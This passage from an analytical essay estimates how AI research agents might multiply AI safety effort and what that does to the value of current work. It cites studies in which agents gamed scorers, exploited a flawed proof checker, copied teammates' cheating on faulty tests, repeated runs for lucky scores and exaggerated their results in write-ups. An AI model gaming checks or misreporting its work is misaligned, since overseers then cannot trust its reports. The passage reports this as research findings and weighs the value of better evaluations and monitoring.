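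Ho and Whitfill warn that experiments can be expensive and may still rely on the wrong model. One reader of their proposal doubted that it would reveal much that ordinary machine-learning research hadn't already covered, and would rather study what prevents AI from doing particular tasks. For safety, such an experiment might measure how a team's test results change when its budget doubles once or twice. Someone would still have to judge how many percentage points of risk reduction a better test result represents.

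## Whether the curve holds when AI multiplies research effort a thousandfold

Doubling one team's budget would test a single doubling of research effort, but AI companies are planning for many more. They are building AI systems that do research, including safety research, and can run them in very large numbers. MacAskill and Moorhouse (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, 2025) calculate that a roughly thousandfold rise in research effort over ten years would produce more than a century of technological progress. They think AI will probably increase research effort by more than that once it can match human researchers.

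A thousandfold rise in research effort is almost exactly ten doublings. If each doubling removes 5% of the remaining risk, ten of them leave 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, so a thousand times as much safety work removes 40% of the risk. At the 3% per doubling that Denkenberger and colleagues use, it removes 26%. Across their range of 0.1% to 10%, it removes between 1% and 65%.

The choice of curve hardly affected the value of the next researcher, but it matters a great deal when research effort grows a thousandfold. In the table, the first doubling of research effort removes 5% of the original risk on every curve.

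| Curve | Share of the original risk removed by a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|
| Linear | All of it, once the stock is 21 times today's |
| Square root | All of it, once the stock is about 86 times today's |
| Logarithmic, in percentage points | 50% |
| Logarithmic, proportional | 40% |
| Saturating exponential, if half the risk is removable | 50%, nearly all of it by the time the stock is 45 times today's |

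A thousandfold increase in research effort is about ten doublings, more than any field in Bloom and colleagues' data went through. Research effort on chips rose 18-fold in 43 years, or 4.2 doublings, and would take about a century to rise a thousandfold at that pace. Even Intel's own research effort, which started from a very low level, went through only 8.4 doublings. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold each year, so it rises a thousandfold in a little over four years. The logarithmic curve would have to hold for more than twice as many doublings as the chip data contain, at about 24 times the pace.

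### Many researchers in a short time

If AI multiplied the number of researchers by a thousand, accumulated research effort would take years to grow by the same factor. In 2025 AI safety had about 1,100 people and perhaps 6,300 researcher-years of past work. If AI supplied the equivalent of 1.1 million researchers, a year of their work would multiply that total by 176, and a thousandfold rise would take nearly six years.

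Even this assumes that twice as many researchers always do twice as much. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ, the parameter for working in parallel, at 0.75, so a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 30 times as fast. They also describe a more pessimistic model, credited to Phil Trammell, in which a growing workforce first takes on the tasks that can be done in parallel, until little remains except waiting for experiments that must run one after another. The pace of progress then rises only with the logarithm of the number of researchers.

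The table applies these assumptions to one year of work by a thousand times as many researchers. Without AI, the stock would grow by about 0.2 doublings in that year.

| How pace depends on the number of researchers | Pace, relative to today | Doublings of the stock in a year | Risk removed, at 5% per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion (λ = 1) | 1,000 times | 7.5 | 32% |
| λ = 0.75 | 178 times | 5.0 | 23% |
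| λ = 0.5 | 32 times | 2.7 | 13% |
| Logarithmic | 6 times | 1.1 | 5% |
| λ = 0.1 | 2 times | 0.4 | 2% |

The published estimates of λ for whole economies cover nearly the full range of values in the table. The same amount of work spread over decades would lose much less, because researchers could read each other's results before choosing what to do next.

Computing power is another limit. If it makes up two-thirds of research effort, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI, a company that multiplies its researchers by a thousand without buying more computers raises its effort only tenfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse instead assume that thinking makes up 70% of research effort, based on labour's share of US R&D spending. At 70%, effort rises 126-fold.

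The number of agents is less likely to be a constraint. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents that could soon exist if they run on cheap models, and 1.1 million is less than a thousandth of that. But running agents takes up chips that experiments also need.

Some work also takes a fixed amount of time. If a tenth of a project's time is spent waiting for results that nobody can hurry, even an unlimited number of agents can finish it at most ten times faster.

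### How well agents do open-ended research

These calculations count an AI agent as a full researcher. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, argues that tests of research agents have mostly used narrow tasks where success is easy to verify, and that agents do much better on those tasks than on open-ended questions.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the researchers who wrote them to grade the results. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese reprint of a report from *Nature*, describes the set-up. One task was to find a way to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was to design a fault detector for a type of neural network. A system built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of computing credits for each task.

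The system ran hundreds of experiments and produced respectable literature reviews, but the researchers gave it 2 out of 6 on one task and 1 out of 6 on the other. It settled on hypotheses too early, failed to go back when a method didn't work, and kept narrowing its conclusions until they meant little. According to R&D World, one agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper. Two papers are a very small sample, and better supporting software might help. But when the researchers repeated one experiment with a different model and different software, nearly every failure recurred.

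Owen and Bye (2026), writing for the research group Epoch AI in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether agents could match a recent discovery they had never seen, a training method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. They gave 3,000 hours of GPU time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked them to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

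Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a high score by chance, and their write-ups exaggerated their results. Newer models with prior knowledge of the human method still didn't fully match it, so carrying out ideas was a problem as well as coming up with them. Prime Intellect also reports that none of its autonomous research runs produced a fundamentally new method.

A thousand agents for every current researcher may therefore add much less than a thousand times the current effort. If each agent contributes 1% as much as a person to an open-ended problem, they add only ten times the current effort. Owen and Bye think progress has been exceptionally fast, so any such estimate of an agent's contribution could soon be out of date.

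In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 while they tried to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Reaching a factor of a thousand would take about twelve successive gains of that size.

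### Agents that do alignment research

Agents have done better on alignment problems that come with a score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments, a problem that resembles people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from the correct answers.

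Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. If the two people worked eight hours a day, the agents worked about seven times as many hours.

The agents in the experiment also duplicated work when Wen and colleagues did not give them separate starting directions. They soon settled on a few ideas and improved more slowly. Assigning each agent a different direction largely solved this.

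The agents' success did not transfer reliably. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on a much larger Claude model with Anthropic's production systems, the score rose by only half a point, which could have been chance. The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. One trick was to work out the correct answer by changing a single answer and seeing whether the score rose.

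In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and flattery. For each failure, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods and testing them on small models. Their best methods also reduced the failure on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

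Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and each winning agent method was the best of about 150. But 30 new agent runs that started from the human ideas did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

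Agents were also much cheaper: one cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the GPUs for its experiments, while Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour. The same money would buy about 37 times as many hours of work from agents, or about five doublings.

### When people can't check the results

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that success on scored problems is a poor guide to alignment research as a whole. Researchers can't safely test a dangerous system by giving it a real chance to cause a catastrophe, so they have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge what those imply about real use. People make systematic mistakes in such judgments, and an agent that learns from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people don't notice. Bowkis and colleagues think this could lead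 a developer to release a misaligned system even if none of the research agents is trying to sabotage the work.

More research may not help if all of it has the same flaw. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of wrongly finding an unsafe model safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about 1 in 10 million. But if there is a 5% chance that a shared assumption makes them all wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%, and a thousand more studies with the same assumption would not bring it below 5%. Returns would then level off instead of following a logarithm. Copies of one model are especially likely to share errors, because they have the same weights and training data.

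Agents can also pick up bad habits from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which about 20,000 agents worked on programming problems. One test in each problem was faulty, and an agent could pass it only by breaking an explicit rule against cheating. In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, compared with 94% of those that saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work.

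An AI reviewer did not solve the problem. It rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw a cheat went on to cheat themselves, even though the cheats they saw were nearly always marked as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The problem may be avoidable, since the models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also cut the share of cheaters in the networks from 30% to 12% after three rounds. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they measure how cheating spreads better than how often it starts. In Chen and colleagues' study, where a monitor checked the code before each run, only 2.4% of methods involved cheating.

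Researchers working on AI capabilities will have the same agents, and they usually have clearer metrics to optimize. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability. Some failures appear only after an agent has worked for days, so testing for them takes much longer than the 30 minutes of training in Chen and colleagues' experiments. If AI makes the safety problem a thousand times as hard, a thousandfold rise in the useful safety stock leaves safety where it started. If the stock rises a hundredfold, safety ends up more than three doublings behind where it started.

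### The mathematical proofs of 2026

Mathematics shows what AI can do when a computer can check the answers. A proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Four years earlier, Kwa had guessed that a thousand times the resources would give humanity a much better than 10% chance of proving it.

On 18 October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026). By the next day, the proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Andreas Maier reported that in November OpenAI released a proof of how the work needed to multiply two large matrices grows with their size. Many researchers had expected a different answer.

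Logarithmic returns could explain these results, because they would produce a sudden burst of proofs if effort doubled many times in a short period. In the AI Impacts data, mathematicians settled about 0.7% of the remaining conjectures each year. If their effort grew by 4% a year, it doubled about every 17 years, and they settled about 11% of the open conjectures during each doubling. At that rate, ten doublings in a year or two would settle about 70% of the open conjectures, which would otherwise take about 170 years.

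We would need to know how much effort AI systems spent on mathematics, including on problems they failed to solve, to tell whether returns were better than this. Progress has also been uneven. P versus NP, which marks the hardest end of Olah's scale for alignment, was still open in late November. *Quanta Magazine*'s "Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits" (2026) reports that AI-assisted searches had raised one record in number theory, the rank of an elliptic curve, only from at least 29 to at least 32.

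The Riemann proof fits Kwa's guess, but we can learn little about the exact odds from one success. Suppose one person had given a thousandfold rise in effort a 10% chance of producing a proof, and another had given it 90%. If AI did raise effective effort that much, the proof favours the second estimate by nine to one. It is much weaker evidence about the chance of solving alignment, because automatic checking affects how useful an hour of AI work is. If a thousand agents try a thousand proofs and 999 fail, the checker discards the failures and only computing time is lost. If a thousand agents propose ways to align a powerful system, people may choose one that merely looks convincing.

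MacAskill and Moorhouse expected AI to speed up mathematics more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) suggests other reasons for differences between fields, such as how much companies spend on training models for each. Companies may also keep some discoveries about AI algorithms secret, so the public record may understate how well agents do AI research.

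Even in mathematics, the checker has to be sound. Google DeepMind researchers gave 100 agents a set of 71 conjectures written in Lean. tbreak reports that after one agent found a flaw in a simple proof checker, false solutions spread to all remaining open problems within 27 minutes. Other agents audited the false proofs and complained without human prompting.

The most plausible reading of the 2026 proofs is that AI supplies far more effective effort where a computer can check the work than where it can't. Suppose safety requires solving two problems, each with a difficulty that is log-uniform over the next ten doublings of effort. If AI multiplies effort a thousandfold on the problem whose solutions a computer can check and only tenfold on the other, the first is almost certain to be solved, but the second has only a 33% chance. The chance of solving both is also about 33%, and more work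 on the first would hardly raise it.

### What happens to the value of work done now

On a logarithmic curve, a large enough rise in AI research makes most human work done today nearly worthless. In the earlier example, each doubling of research lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. If the final stock of research is a thousand times larger, a researcher-year's chance of averting catastrophe falls from 1 in 440,000 to 1 in 440 million. With λ at 0.75, the larger workforce would do as much in two days as today's field does in a year. Doing a year of ordinary work now would therefore save that workforce only two days, and some of the work would no longer apply to the systems in use by then.

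Chen and colleagues' results support this view for the kind of work they tested, since starting from human ideas gave their agents no advantage.

But the value of a researcher-year today falls to a thousandth only if the rise in effort is certain to come in time. If there is a 50% chance that dangerous AI arrives before AI does much safety research, the researcher-year keeps half its value, and if the chance is 10%, it keeps a tenth. This is Cotton-Barratt's hedging argument again, and it is stronger here because the two possible stocks of research differ so much in size.

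MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can't leave every problem to later AI, because some problems will arrive before AI can help with them and some opportunities will close early. Tasks that can't wait include making institutions faster and agreeing to share power before anyone has superintelligence. For these tasks, only the work people do before the deadline counts, so a thousandfold rise in research effort afterwards doesn't lower the value of an extra year of work before it.

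The case for early work is strongest when that work makes later research more productive or more trustworthy. Raising the productivity of all later research by 0.1% adds about 0.001b to the benefit, whether the stock is 6,300 or 6.3 million researcher-years. The table compares this with ordinary work.

| Work done today | Chance that it averts the catastrophe |
|---|---|
| An ordinary researcher-year, if effort doesn't rise | 1 in 440,000 |
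| An ordinary researcher-year, if there is an even chance of a thousandfold rise | 1 in 870,000 |
| An ordinary researcher-year, if a thousandfold rise is certain | 1 in 440 million |
| A year that makes all later research 0.1% more productive | 1 in 69,000 |

Designing better tests is a good candidate for such work. Wen and colleagues think the main constraint on alignment research is shifting from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations that agents can use without exploiting them. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) finds that people still play a pivotal part when agents create benchmarks, particularly in coming up with ideas. Chen and colleagues' agents also relied on tests and papers that people had written. When working on flattery, the agents closed 29% of the gap to a perfect score if they reviewed the literature first and 21% if they didn't, though each figure comes from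 a single run.

Making the first research agents trustworthy could be worth even more. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of agents helps judge whether the next is safe, so an early mistake can affect every later judgment. If automated research will remove 40% of the risk when the first agents are trustworthy and none of it otherwise, raising the chance that they are trustworthy by one percentage point removes 0.4% of the risk. At 5% per doubling, about 350 researcher-years of ordinary work would achieve the same reduction today.

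If all 1,100 people in the field each made later research 0.1% more productive every year, together they would triple its productivity annually, so 0.1% is far too high for a typical project. It might be realistic for someone who builds a test or monitoring method that most automated researchers will use.
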